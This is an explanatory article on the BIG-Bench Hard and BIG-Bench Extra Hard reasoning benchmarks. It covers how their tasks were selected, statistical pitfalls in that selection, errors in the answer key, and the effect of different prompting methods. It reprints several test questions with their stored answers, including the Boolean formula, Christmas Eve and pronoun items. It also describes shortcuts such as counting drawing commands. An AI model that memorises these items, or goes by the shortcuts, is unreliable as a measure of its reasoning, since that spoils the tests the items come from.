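# BIG-Bench Hard and its successors: choosing, running and interpreting reasoning tests on which language models failed

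## BIG-bench and the test suites made from its hardest tasks

BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) is a collection of 6,511 questions on which language models used to do badly. Mirac Suzgun and colleagues assembled it in 2022 from 23 tasks in BIG-bench, a much larger collection from the same year. They chose tasks on which the best reported model had not beaten the average human rater. BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), released in February 2025, replaces each of those 23 tasks with a harder one.

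A language model is a machine-learning system that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. It learns to do this from enormous quantities of text, much of it from the internet. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. A program gives the model each question, compares the reply with the known answer and reports the model's accuracy, which is the share of correct replies. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, traces this way of measuring progress to the late 1980s, when the American defence research agency DARPA adopted it. As a safeguard, developers trained a system on one portion of the data and tested it on another. This safeguard is weaker for language models because the test questions may also be on the internet.

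### BIG-bench

BIG-bench, short for "Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark", holds 204 tasks contributed by 450 authors from 132 institutions. The organisers wanted to test what language models could do and extrapolate what later ones would be able to do, and they thought existing benchmarks were unsuited to either purpose. According to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), they objected that those benchmarks could not reveal new and unexpected abilities that might appear as models grew, or show how broad current abilities were. Many also relied on answers from hired labellers who were neither experts nor the task's designers.

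BIG-bench's organisers let anyone submit a task. Reviewers judged submissions against ten criteria, and contributors had to explain why the ability their task tested was worth measuring. The tasks were meant mainly for models that had been through general training but had no extra training on the task itself. According to Kearns, they range from biology and physics through common sense and logic puzzles to tests of social bias.

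People also answered the questions, which provided a baseline for the models' scores. The "average human rater" score is the mean for the people who answered a task, as distinct from the best score among them. Some BIG-bench tasks must have lacked a human baseline, because *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues, 2023) lists the lack of one among the reasons for leaving a task out of BBH. Kearns, however, writes that every task had one.

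### BBH and BBEH

BBH is a hard subset, meaning a group of tasks taken from a larger benchmark because models did badly on them. The tasks were hard for the models of 2022, but a patient twelve-year-old could answer many of the questions. For each task with many questions, Suzgun and colleagues kept a random sample of 250.

*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (BBEH; Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) replaces each BBH task with one that is either newly written or adapted from another research dataset, rather than taking harder tasks from BIG-bench. Each BBEH task has 200 questions, except one on ambiguous pronouns, which has 120. A smaller version, BBEH Mini, is meant for quick and cheap runs.

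| Suite | Year | Tasks | Questions | Origin of the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-bench | 2022 | 204 | varies by task | open call to researchers and the public |
| BBH | 2022 | 23 | 6,511 | BIG-bench tasks on which models trailed the average human rater |
| BBEH | 2025 | 23 | 4,520 | one harder replacement for each BBH task |
| BBEH Mini | 2025 | 23 | 460 | 20 random questions from each BBEH task |

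*ReSyn* (2026), which uses BBEH to test a training method, describes each BBEH task as testing the same skill as the BBH task it replaces, at a higher level of difficulty. Kazemi and colleagues describe the replacements more loosely, and more accurately, as covering a similar domain and testing similar skills or more of them. For example, the BBH task on spotting errors in translations is replaced by puzzles in which the model must infer the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few examples. Another BBH task asks the model to close brackets correctly, and its replacement asks the model to find the first mistake in someone else's attempt to close them. A drop in score from a BBH task to its BBEH replacement therefore reflects both greater difficulty and a partly different task.

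Some papers, such as *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026), count 27 tasks in BBH rather than 23, with the same 6,511 questions. Both counts are correct, because two of the tasks, Logical Deduction (putting objects in order from clues) and Tracking Shuffled Objects (following a series of swaps), come in three sizes each, with three, five and seven objects. Counting each task once gives 23, and counting each size separately gives 27. *Effects of structure on reasoning in instance-level Self-Discover* (Gunasekara and Ratnayake, 2025) calls the 27-task version an expanded set, but nothing has been added to it.

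*Abstraction-of-Thought Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2024) lists the question counts for the 27 parts of BIG-Bench Hard. Of these, 24 have 250 questions each, and the other three are Causal Judgement with 187, Snarks with 178 and Penguins in a Table with 146, which makes 6,511 in total. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) also gives a total of 6,511 but describes the suite as 23 tasks of 250 questions, which would make only 5,750.

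Logical Deduction and Tracking Shuffled Objects together carry about 9 per cent of the weight in an average over 23 tasks, but 22 per cent in an average over 27. Some published analyses cover fewer tasks. Kearns used 19 because the public leaderboard that supplied the scores did not report four of the tasks for every model. Two BBH averages are comparable only if they cover the same tasks and count them the same way.

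### Two families of task

Schaeffer and colleagues divide BBH roughly into algorithmic tasks and more traditional language tasks. An algorithmic task can be solved by a mechanical procedure, usually one that a short computer program could carry out. The language tasks depend on knowing a language well or knowing about the world. The table follows *Abstraction-of-Thought Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, which classifies 11 tasks as algorithmic and 12 as language tasks.

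| Algorithmic | Language or world knowledge |
|---|---|
| Boolean Expressions: work out whether a logical formula is true | Causal Judgement: predict how a typical person would answer a question about cause or intention |
| Dyck Languages: close a string of brackets correctly | Date Understanding: work out a date from a short description |
| Geometric Shapes: name the shape that a list of drawing commands produces | Disambiguation QA: decide whom a pronoun refers to, if anyone can tell |
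| Logical Deduction: put objects in order from clues | Formal Fallacies: decide whether an argument follows from its premises |
| Multistep Arithmetic: evaluate a nested sum | Hyperbaton: pick the sentence with its adjectives in the right order |
| Navigate: decide whether a list of moves leads back to the start | Movie Recommendation: pick a film similar to those on a list |
| Object Counting: count the fruits, say, in a list of possessions | Penguins in a Table: answer a question about a small table |
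| Temporal Sequences: find the free slot in somebody's day | Reasoning about Colored Objects: answer a question about the colours of things on a surface |
| Tracking Shuffled Objects: say who holds what after a series of swaps | Ruin Names: pick the funny one-letter change to a film's or band's name |
| Web of Lies: work out who is truthful from a chain of accusations | Salient Translation Error Detection: classify the mistake in a translation from German |
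| Word Sorting: put words in alphabetical order | Snarks: pick the sarcastic one of two similar sentences |
| | Sports Understanding: judge whether a sentence about sport is plausible |

Kearns reprints sample questions. In one from Boolean Expressions, the model must evaluate the formula `not ( ( not not True ) )`, which requires no outside knowledge except the meaning of "not". The two inner "nots" cancel out, so the inner bracket is True, and the remaining "not" makes the whole formula False.

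A Date Understanding question begins "Today is Christmas Eve of 1937" and asks for the date ten days ago, with six dates to choose from. The subtraction is trivial, but the solver must already know that Christmas Eve falls on 24 December. A Disambiguation QA question gives the sentence "The chief told the counselor that they took the day off" and asks whether "they" refers to the chief, the counselor or is "ambiguous". The stored answer is the chief. That answer relies on a sense of what people normally bother to tell each other, since no rule of grammar settles it, and a careful reader could argue for "ambiguous".

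Answers in the language family depend on human agreement, unlike the value of a formula. Causal Judgement is the clearest example, because its questions explicitly ask what a typical person would say. Among the tasks that need world knowledge, *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (2023) distinguishes Sports Understanding and Movie Recommendation, which require facts, from Causal Judgement and Ruin Names, which require a more general understanding of how people think and what English speakers find funny.

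The division into two families is a slightly awkward convention. It puts Formal Fallacies with the language tasks, although it tests logic. *Learning More from Less* (2026) uses five groups, placing Formal Fallacies with Boolean Expressions and Date Understanding with tasks about space and time. *Effectiveness of Chain-of-Thought in Distilling Reasoning Capability from Large Language Models* (Do, Doddipatla and Knill, 2025) uses four groups and treats Penguins in a Table as a test of world knowledge, though the table contains all the facts about the penguins. The meaning of a claim that a model is good at "the algorithmic tasks" or weak on "knowledge" therefore depends on which grouping the author used.

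### Prompts, reasoning models and worn-out tests

A prompt is the text that a model receives. Direct prompting asks for the answer alone, while chain-of-thought prompting gets the model to write intermediate steps first. For the Boolean formula above, the direct answer is "False". The chain-of-thought answer, which Schaeffer and colleagues show next to it, states the order of operations, names the inner bracket, works out its value, puts that value back into the formula and then gives the final answer.

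Testers also choose whether to include solved examples in the prompt. A few-shot prompt has a few of them before the real question, while a zero-shot prompt has none. Either kind can be used with direct or chain-of-thought prompting. BBH comes with few-shot prompts for both, and the chain-of-thought prompts contain three worked examples for each task.

Developers train reasoning models to produce long reasoning before they answer, so these models write out steps even when the prompt doesn't ask for them. Kazemi and colleagues report results for reasoning models separately from those for other models, which they call general-purpose.

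Benchmarks also become less useful over time. Saturation occurs when leading models score so near the maximum that a test no longer separates them. BBH is saturated. Kazemi and colleagues report that by early 2025 the leading models were scoring above 90 per cent on it and developers had stopped including it in their announcements. Contamination occurs when test questions or answers appear in a model's training data. A contaminated model may be reproducing a memorised answer rather than working it out, and its score alone does not show which.

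### What a score is evidence of

Kazemi and colleagues examined the BBH tasks and listed eleven broad skills needed to solve them, including deductive logic, arithmetic, spatial understanding and a sense of humour. They consider this variety the main reason for BBH's success as a proxy for general reasoning. But because the list is based only on the tasks, it describes the skills the questions seem to require, which may not be the ones a model uses to answer them.

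Kearns describes this gap using a term from psychology, construct validity. A test has construct validity if it measures the trait it is supposed to measure. Kearns complains that researchers often report benchmark scores as if they were the ability itself. Anyone who builds one of these suites, runs it or reads a claim based on it therefore has to ask what the suite measures and what a high or low score allows one to conclude.

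The Christmas Eve question shows why neither is easy. Only one of the six dates offered is in 1937, so a model could get full marks by matching the year, without subtracting anything or knowing when Christmas Eve is. Another model might calculate the date correctly and reply "14 December 1937", but get zero if the scoring program accepts only the letter of an option.

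## Selecting tasks on which models failed

Suzgun and colleagues removed almost nine-tenths of BIG-bench to arrive at the 23 tasks of BBH, mostly for reasons unrelated to difficulty. They first dropped tasks that were awkward to run or score, then compared the best reported model with the average human rater on the remaining tasks, and finally removed some more by hand.

| Reason for removal | Tasks removed | Tasks left |
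|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 209 |
| More than three subtasks | 22 | 187 |
| Fewer than 103 examples | 57 | 130 |
| No human-rater score | 45 | 85 |
| Neither multiple choice nor exact match | 7 | 78 |
| Best reported model beat the average human rater | 42 | 36 |
| Unsuitable on inspection | 13 | 23 |

These counts come from the systems-analysis.ru wiki article *Big-Bench Hard*. Schaeffer and colleagues list the same rules in the same order but give no counts and omit the final step, so the 23 tasks appear to be all that remained after the comparison with people. The starting figure of 209 is slightly higher than the usual 204 for BIG-bench, presumably because people counted the tasks at different times or in different ways.

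### What each rule gains and loses

Small changes to BBH's selection rules would have produced a noticeably different benchmark. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022), a paper on getting models to write instructions for other models, also selects tasks from BIG-bench. It follows BBH's approach but makes several of the rules stricter, and it names every task that each rule removed. Six of BBH's 23 tasks fail the stricter rules. Boolean Expressions, Multistep Arithmetic and Web of Lies fail because they are not in BIG-bench's standard data format. Logical Deduction and Tracking Shuffled Objects fail because they have more than one subtask, and Penguins in a Table fails because it has fewer than 150 examples.

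BBH allows a task at most three subtasks, and Logical Deduction has exactly three, one for each of its sizes. The limit keeps the suite manageable, since a task with dozens of subtasks is practically a benchmark in itself, but it also excludes broad tasks. The stricter limit of one subtask removed 43 tasks, including ones on physics and unit conversion.

The minimum of 103 examples allows three to show the model in a prompt and 100 to test it on. With fewer test questions, scores would be too imprecise to compare. But a minimum is more likely to exclude handwritten tasks, because a person has to write each example, while a program can easily generate a thousand. The stricter selection's minimum of 150 excluded 53 tasks, including English proverbs, Persian idioms, dark humour and mathematical induction. The minimum of 103 probably tilted BBH towards tasks that a program can generate.

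Forty-five tasks were removed because they had no human score to compare with the models' scores. The stricter selection lost only seven tasks at this step, since it also accepted tasks that reported a score for random guessing. Four of those seven involve Russian, Persian, Swahili or a mixture of Hindi and English, which suggests that this rule most affects languages for which raters were hard to find.

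The scoring rule allows only multiple-choice tasks and tasks scored by exact match, where the reply must be identical to the stored answer. A program can then mark thousands of replies at almost no cost, without relying on a judge whose marks might be disputed. The rule excludes tasks with many good answers, including all open-ended writing. The stricter selection lost ten tasks at this step, including conversation, text generation and turning questions into database queries. A high BBH score is therefore not evidence that a model can write a clear paragraph.

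Only 78 tasks, or 37 per cent, reached the comparison with human raters. The best reported model had beaten the average rater on 42 of them, which left 36.

Suzgun and colleagues then removed 13 of those 36 by hand. According to systems-analysis.ru, some required highly specialised knowledge or impractically long procedures, and others were ambiguous or unsuited to chain-of-thought prompting. Examples include following a game of chess, classifying extremely long texts and judging whether an action is morally permissible. Removing these tasks makes BBH more usable, but it also leaves out some of the hardest material in BIG-bench. The choice also depends on personal judgement. In the stricter selection, the authors set aside whatever they could not solve within an hour or without specialist knowledge, and rejected Geometric Shapes, which is in BBH.

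Researchers still use this kind of filter. *StrategyBench* (2026), which tests whether models can work out a general strategy from examples, starts with a BBH-style selection from BIG-bench. It excludes tasks without fixed answers, subjective or sensitive tasks, and questions longer than 2,500 characters, partly to reduce computing costs.

### Chance in the comparison with people

A score on a limited number of questions is partly luck. Suppose a model and the average human rater would both get 70 per cent on an unlimited supply of questions of some kind, and a task contains 100 of them. The model's score then varies around 70 with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. For simplicity, take the human score as exactly 70. The model scores 70 or less about half the time, so about half of such tasks enter the hard subset by chance, as tasks on which models have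 not beaten people.

In the cases that pass, the model's average score is about 66.5. On 100 new questions the same model would average 70 again, so its score would appear to rise by 3.5 points even though the model had not changed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

A task is most likely to pass by luck when the model and human scores are close. If the model's true score is 70 and the human score is 65, the task passes about one time in six. With a human score of 60, it passes about one time in fifty. A task on which models truly score 40 and people score 90 passes because models are worse at it. Using more questions also reduces the effect of luck, since the standard error falls to 2.9 points with 250 questions. The number of tasks in BBH by luck depends on how many of the 78 tasks had close scores.

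BBH's questions also came from the same tasks that Suzgun and colleagues had just filtered. If a model did badly because those questions happened to suit it poorly, it will mostly do badly on them again. An equally able model with different weak spots doesn't have this disadvantage. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) similarly warns that when the makers of a test set use a model to find difficult questions, the set can overstate the difficulty for that model. The models of 2022 may therefore look slightly worse on BBH, compared with later ones, than they really were.

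A model's replies can also vary by chance from one run to the next. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, 128 attempts at each of 60 problems from an American mathematics competition. The model never solved 25 of them. When they ran it again without further training, it solved seven of those 25, each exactly once in 128 attempts. Across 110 comparisons of this kind, an unchanged model solved about 18 per cent of the problems it had previously never solved. Retesting the model only on the problems it had failed would therefore have shown improvement even though the model had not changed.

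Using the best score from several models has the opposite effect, and can remove tasks on which no model is really better than people. Suppose five models all have a true score of 70 on the 100-question task and their scores vary independently by chance. The best of the five will score about 75 on average. The task passes the filter only if all five score 70 or less, which happens less than one time in twenty.

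Real models tend to fail on the same questions, which weakens the effect. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) repeatedly resampled the questions in 14 current benchmarks and ranked the models again. They estimated that luck had inflated the top score by 0.09 to 3.86 points. For BBH, the balance between tasks wrongly kept and tasks wrongly removed depends on how many models had reported scores on each task and how similar their failures were.

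Repeated testing reduces both errors. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) describes a hard subset of 82 tasks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. Three leading models each attempted every candidate task three times in each of two software set-ups, making 18 trials per task. The builders kept a task only if at most six trials succeeded. If the trials were independent and each had an even chance of success, a task would be kept about 12 per cent of the time. It would be kept half the time if selection depended on failure in a single trial.

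### Errors in the answer key

A model also fails a question when its answer is right but the answer key is wrong. Selecting questions that models failed can therefore pick up faulty questions along with hard ones.

The clearest measurements come from image recognition. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) used 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard test set whose labels other researchers had rechecked by hand. Of all the labels, 11.1 per cent were wrong. The figure rose to 28 per cent among photographs that one particular classifier got wrong, and to 61 per cent among those that all 66 classifiers got wrong. Only 11 per cent of this last group were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, which is what a test-builder would hope to find. Careful inspection seems to help. Guo puts the error rate at 10 per cent, no worse than in ImageNet as a whole, for ImageNet-A, a published hard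 set whose makers also checked the images by eye.

Errors in the answer key should be much less of a problem for BBH than for a set of individually selected questions. Suzgun and colleagues selected whole tasks, so a few wrong answers in the key could not get a task through the filter unless it was already near the cutoff. Those errors also lower the human raters' scores, since raters and models are graded against the same key.

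Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked 600 BBH questions, 200 each from Logical Deduction, Object Counting and Navigate. They gave every question to several of the leading models of January 2025 and inspected by hand each question that at least one model got wrong. Nine questions, or 1.5 per cent, were badly posed, and none had a wrong stored answer. All nine were in one task, apparently Object Counting, where the right number can depend on which items one counts as part of a category. They make up 4.5 per cent of the questions checked in that task, so a model that scores 96 per cent on it may have made no real mistakes.

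The true rate could be higher, because this method misses a faulty question if every model agrees with the answer key. The three tasks are also among the least likely to contain errors, because they are all algorithmic. Vendrow and colleagues found problems with up to 30 per cent of the questions in older reading-comprehension tests, where several answers may be acceptable.

No comparable audit seems to exist for BBH's language tasks, where answers are most likely to be disputed, as in the earlier question about the chief, the counselor and the day off. Applying the 1.5 per cent figure to BBH as a whole would therefore be a mistake.

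Schaeffer and colleagues found errors in the worked examples that come with BBH, rather than in the answer key. In one example for Multistep Arithmetic, −41 turns into −61, and the next line gives −61 × −3 as 123. The final answer is still correct, because −41 × −3 is 123. They also found errors in the examples for Navigate and Web of Lies. Suzgun and colleagues confirmed all three and accepted the corrections.

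### Hard for the models and prompts of 2022

The label "hard" depended on the prompts used in 2022 as well as on the models, and it began to go out of date almost immediately. According to systems-analysis.ru, in the first tests on BBH, three large models using direct prompting each beat the average human rater on four to six of the 23 tasks. With chain-of-thought prompting, the best of the three went from beating the average rater on five tasks to beating it on 17.

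Even the wording of the instruction made a large difference. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* compares instructions written by people with instructions that a language model wrote and an automatic search selected. On a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is the level of a human expert, the selected instruction raised the score on Object Counting from 2 to 44 and on Navigate from −8 to 12, but lowered it on Ruin Names from about 1 to −15. The model saw no solved examples in these tests, so the instruction probably mattered more than it would in a few-shot prompt. Still, a task could look hard partly because its instruction didn't suit the model.

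None of the filter's six steps involved looking at training text either, so the hard subset is not necessarily a sample of the long tail, the many kinds of problem that each appear rarely in that text. Success on rare problems would be better evidence that a model does more than repeat familiar patterns. But BBH includes Word Sorting, Multistep Arithmetic and Object Counting, and alphabetical lists, sums and inventories can hardly be rare on the internet. Models can also fail on familiar material, for instance when they have to keep track of many changes without writing anything down.

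### Guessing, short questions and shortcuts

When Kazemi and colleagues set out to replace BBH in 2025, they looked for features of its tasks that made high scores too easy to get. One was that many tasks have few possible answers. Eight of the 23 tasks have only two, so a model that guesses gets about half the questions right. Another five tasks have at most five possible answers.

The table below shows how many options Kearns counts for 19 of the tasks as they appear on a public leaderboard, and the score that guessing would give.

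| Options | Score from guessing | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | Boolean Expressions, Causal Judgement, Formal Fallacies, Hyperbaton, Navigate, Snarks, Sports Understanding, Web of Lies |
| 3 | 33% | Disambiguation QA |
| 4 | 25% | Temporal Sequences |
| 5 | 20% | Penguins in a Table |
| 6 | 17% | Date Understanding, Movie Recommendation, Ruin Names |
| 7 in the largest size | 14% in the largest size | Logical Deduction, Tracking Shuffled Objects |
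| 11 | 9% | Geometric Shapes |
| 18 | 6% | Reasoning about Colored Objects |
| 19 | 5% | Object Counting |

The leaderboard turns every task into multiple choice, including Object Counting, which otherwise asks for a number and is much harder to guess. For the original BBH, systems-analysis.ru gives an average guessing score of about 25.7 per cent over the 23 tasks. The eight tasks with two possible answers account for about 17 of those 25.7 points.

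The same score can represent different amounts of knowledge on tasks with different numbers of answer options. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, with a chance *c* of being right. Its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*. A score of 70 per cent then means that the model knew 40 per cent of the answers on a two-answer task, but about 68 per cent on Reasoning about Colored Objects, which has 18 options.

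The questions are also short. Kazemi and colleagues report an average length of about 700 characters, or little more than a hundred words, and note that answering usually takes few steps of reasoning. This is partly because Suzgun and colleagues manually removed tasks with extremely long texts or impractically long solutions. BBH is therefore a poor guide to how well a model can find the relevant facts in a long document or reason through dozens of steps.

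Some tasks can also be solved without the reasoning they seem to require. Geometric Shapes gives its drawing commands in SVG, a text format for graphics, and Kazemi and colleagues noticed that three line commands always mean a triangle. A model can therefore get the answer by counting the commands, without working out where the lines go. Comparing model scores with human scores would not expose such a shortcut while models were still failing the task, because a task with an undiscovered shortcut looks as hard as one without.

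## Prompting a model: direct answers, written reasoning and code

A language model can pass or fail the same BBH task depending on how the tester prompts it. In the first BBH tests, in 2022, switching to chain-of-thought prompting raised the number of tasks on which OpenAI's Codex beat the average human rater from five to 17. With the same switch, OpenAI's InstructGPT reached 15 tasks and Google's PaLM reached 10. The technology news site Synced (2022) gives all three chain-of-thought counts, and *Reactor Mk.1 performances* (2024), a paper on another model's test scores, gives the same counts for PaLM and Codex.

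Much stronger models have since replaced all three, but the results still matter to anyone running a test, because only the prompt changed between the two sets of scores.

### Where written reasoning helped

A count of tasks passed does not show how far each score moved. *Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) lists scores on every BBH task for text-davinci-003, another OpenAI model of that period. The model's average rose from 55 per cent with direct prompting to 72 per cent with chain-of-thought prompting, while the average human rater scored 68 per cent. The table shows scores for some of the tasks.

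| Task | Average human rater | Direct prompting | Chain-of-thought prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web of Lies | 81 | 54 | 100 |
| Tracking Shuffled Objects | 65 | 25 | 72 |
| Multistep Arithmetic | 10 | 0 | 48 |
| Date Understanding | 77 | 61 | 84 |
| Sports Understanding | 71 | 72 | 96 |
| Word Sorting | 63 | 51 | 50 |
| Formal Fallacies | 91 | 56 | 56 |
| Ruin Names | 78 | 76 | 70 |

On Web of Lies and Tracking Shuffled Objects, direct answers scored barely above guessing, which would get 50 and 23 per cent respectively. Written reasoning raised the average on the algorithmic tasks from 41 to 71 per cent. It raised the average on the language tasks only from 67 to 74 per cent, and all of that gain came from four tasks. Scores on Date Understanding, Penguins in a Table, Reasoning about Colored Objects and Sports Understanding each rose by 20 to 24 points, while scores on the other eight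 fell by about two points on average.

Sports Understanding questions require reasoning steps as well as knowledge of sport. Cohen and Cohen (2024), in *Watch Your Steps*, use the example of a sentence about the American football player Drew Brees going for it on fourth down. To judge whether the sentence is plausible, a model has to identify the player's sport, identify the sport the action belongs to and check whether they match. It has much less reasoning to write down when choosing the funniest misspelling of a film title.

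*Reprompting* (2023), a paper on generating worked examples automatically, makes a similar distinction. It lists Logical Deduction, Geometric Shapes and Temporal Sequences among the tasks that benefit substantially from written reasoning. On Formal Fallacies, Movie Recommendation and Word Sorting, the benefit is small or inconsistent. A tester who wants the highest score on every task therefore can't rely on chain-of-thought prompting for all of them.

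### Why written steps help

Suppose Alice has a red book, Bob a blue one and Claire a green one. Alice and Bob swap books, then Bob and Claire swap, and finally Alice and Claire swap. Which book does Claire have at the end?

With direct prompting, the model has to reply "blue" straight away. With chain-of-thought prompting, it can write down who has what after each swap:

| | Alice | Bob | Claire |
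|---|---|---|---|
| Start | red | blue | green |
| After Alice and Bob swap | blue | red | green |
| After Bob and Claire swap | blue | green | red |
| After Alice and Claire swap | red | green | blue |

A language model does a limited amount of computation before each word it writes. To answer directly, it must work through all three swaps before its first word. If it writes the table, it needs to apply only one swap at a time, because it can read the result of the earlier swaps from the previous line. Writing the table also lets the model do more computation on the problem.

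The full record is necessary even though the question is only about Claire. Someone who ignores the first swap because it doesn't involve Claire will conclude that she ends up with the red book. Kazemi and colleagues saw models make this mistake on the harder BBEH version of the task.

An experiment by Li and colleagues nearly isolates the effect of storing states. They had text-davinci-003 predict the output of short programs. On Tracking Shuffled Objects, it scored 24 per cent when it gave only the final answer and 71 per cent when it also wrote out the values of the variables along the way. Those scores nearly match the 25 per cent from direct prompting and the 72 per cent from chain-of-thought prompting. On Web of Lies, writing out the values raised the score from 50 to 96 per cent.

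It didn't help on Multistep Arithmetic, where the model scored about zero either way. A single line of code can hold the whole sum, so the model probably had no useful intermediate values to record.

### Worked examples with invalid reasoning

To test whether a model learns how to reason from the worked examples in BBH's chain-of-thought prompts, Schaeffer and colleagues made the reasoning in those examples invalid. Earlier experiments had suggested that invalid examples work almost as well as valid ones, but critics objected that the tasks were too few and too easy to support a firm conclusion. BBH provided more tasks and harder ones.

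Schaeffer and colleagues compared three prompts for each task. The first asked for the answer alone. The second used valid worked examples: the published ones, with the errors they found corrected. For the third, they rewrote the reasoning to include invalid or nonsensical steps but still reach the correct answer. They wrote each invalid example once and did not adjust it to improve the score.

One example uses the Boolean formula worked through earlier, `not ( ( not not True ) )`, which is False. The invalid version begins with the correct rules about brackets and the order of operations, but then adds a false rule that English does not permit multiple negatives. This rule reduces `(not not True)` to `(not True)`, and then the whole formula to `not True`, which is False. In an invalid example for Date Understanding, tomorrow is 11/12/2019. The reasoning gives today's date as 11/12/2018 and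 the date a year ago as 11/11/2018. Both steps are wrong, but the final date is right.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested only Codex because they could afford to test just one model, the public had no access to PaLM, and Codex had outscored InstructGPT in the 2022 results. They gave it about 200 to 250 questions per task and counted an answer as correct only if it was identical to the stored one. Their scores for direct and valid chain-of-thought prompting closely matched the published ones on every task except Word Sorting.

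Averaged over all the tasks, valid examples gave the highest accuracy, invalid examples came close behind, and direct prompting came last. The paper shows the averages in a chart, but its text gives only their order. No prompt was best on every task.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that valid reasoning in the examples is not the main reason chain-of-thought prompts work. This is a reasonable conclusion for Codex, but it covers only the reasoning in the prompt. The reasoning Codex then wrote may still have been valid, because Codex could have learned the rules of Boolean logic in training and used the examples only as a cue to write out steps. The invalid examples also kept some useful content, such as the correct order of operations.

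*Text and Patterns* (2022) examines what worked examples contribute by altering the reasoning in them. Codex solved 20.8 per cent of school mathematics problems with direct prompting, and 60.8 per cent when the reasoning in the examples imitated the inverted grammar of Yoda, the Star Wars character. It solved only 33.0 per cent when the words within the sentences were in random order. Codex apparently coped much better with odd phrasing than with text that no longer made sense as a sequence.

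Li and colleagues kept the reasoning valid but took the examples from other BBH tasks. For text-davinci-003, this cut the advantage of chain-of-thought over direct prompting from 17 points to 5. Examples from the same task evidently did more than cue the model to reason; they showed it, for instance, what to keep track of in that kind of question. For GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model, the advantage fell only from 19 points to 14.

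### Letting the model write code

A model can make mistakes in a long calculation even when it writes out its reasoning. A correct program won't, but it is hard to write a program that recognises sarcasm. Li and colleagues designed Chain of Code to combine the strengths of written reasoning and code. The model writes a program to solve the question, a Python interpreter runs the lines it can, and the model predicts the results of the others.

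One of their examples asks how many fruits somebody has, given an orange, a violin, two peaches, an apple, a pepper and three plums. The process has four steps:

1. The model writes a program that lists the objects with their quantities, goes through them one by one and adds the quantity to a total whenever `is_fruit(object)` is true.
2. The interpreter runs the first lines, which store the list and set the total to zero.
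3. The interpreter fails at `is_fruit`, because nobody has defined that function. The model receives the question, the earlier lines and the current values of the variables, and predicts whether the object is a fruit.
4. The interpreter takes over again with that result and does the addition. The total is seven, since the model does not count the pepper.

With this method, text-davinci-003 averaged 84 per cent on BBH and beat the average human rater on 18 of the 23 tasks, compared with 15 for chain-of-thought prompting and 6 for direct prompting. The table gives the averages by task family. In the "Python only" column, programs the interpreter could not run counted as failures. In the "model only" column, the model simulated the whole program and wrote out the intermediate values.

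| Tasks | Average human rater | Direct | Chain-of-thought | Chain of Code | Python only | Model only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 64 | 41 | 71 | 95 | 80 | 58 |
| Language | 71 | 67 | 74 | 74 | 18 | 68 |
| All | 68 | 55 | 72 | 84 | 48 | 63 |

On average, code outperformed chain-of-thought prompting on the algorithmic tasks and matched it on the language tasks, though scores on individual language tasks differed widely between the two methods. Hyperbaton rose from 64 with chain-of-thought to 98 with code, because a program can compare the positions of adjectives once the model has classified them. Ruin Names fell from 70 to 55, and Li and colleagues cite it as a task on which code doesn't help.

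The 95 per cent on algorithmic tasks measures how well the model turns a question into code rather than how well it calculates, because Python did the arithmetic. On Multistep Arithmetic, the model scored 100 per cent when Python ran the program and zero when the model simulated the same kind of program. Writing such code is a useful ability, but the human raters had no interpreter, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. BBEH later redesigned the Boolean task so that a line of Python would no longer solve it.

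### What sets off reasoning in newer models

Reasoning models write out steps without being asked, and many recent general-purpose models need little prompting to do so, which raises the question of whether a tester's phrasing still matters. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tried to start the reasoning without any request. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once.

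The researchers compared these features under direct and chain-of-thought prompting on 1,000 school mathematics problems. They chose one or a few features that were linked to reasoning and improved the model's answers when strengthened. Then they gave the model new questions with a direct prompt and strengthened the chosen features only at the first step of its reply. The table shows accuracy on the test they call BBH, which consists only of Logical Deduction with three objects.

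| Model | Direct | Direct, with features strengthened | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 50.8 | 61.6 | 77.2 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 94.0 | 93.6 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 39.6 | 66.4 | 82.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 83.2 | 88.4 | 98.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 59.6 | 65.6 | 50.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 86.4 | 95.6 | 95.2 |

Strengthening the features helped five of the six models, but four of the six still fell 6 to 16 points short of their accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting. He et al. describe the two methods' accuracy as comparable, which is too generous for this task. The experiment still supports the idea that a request to reason activates an ability the model already has. Weakening 25 of these features in Qwen3-4B during chain-of-thought prompting cut its accuracy from 98.8 to 62.8 per cent. Its replies were nearly as long as before, so length alone evidently doesn't produce correct answers.

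He et al. also tried different requests with LLaMA-3.1-8B on the mathematics problems. "Explain how", "Solve carefully" and "Think" all activated the same feature as a request for step-by-step reasoning, and accuracy was similar. A tester therefore has little to gain from searching for the best wording. But whether the model reasons at all can greatly affect accuracy, as the gap between the direct and chain-of-thought columns shows.

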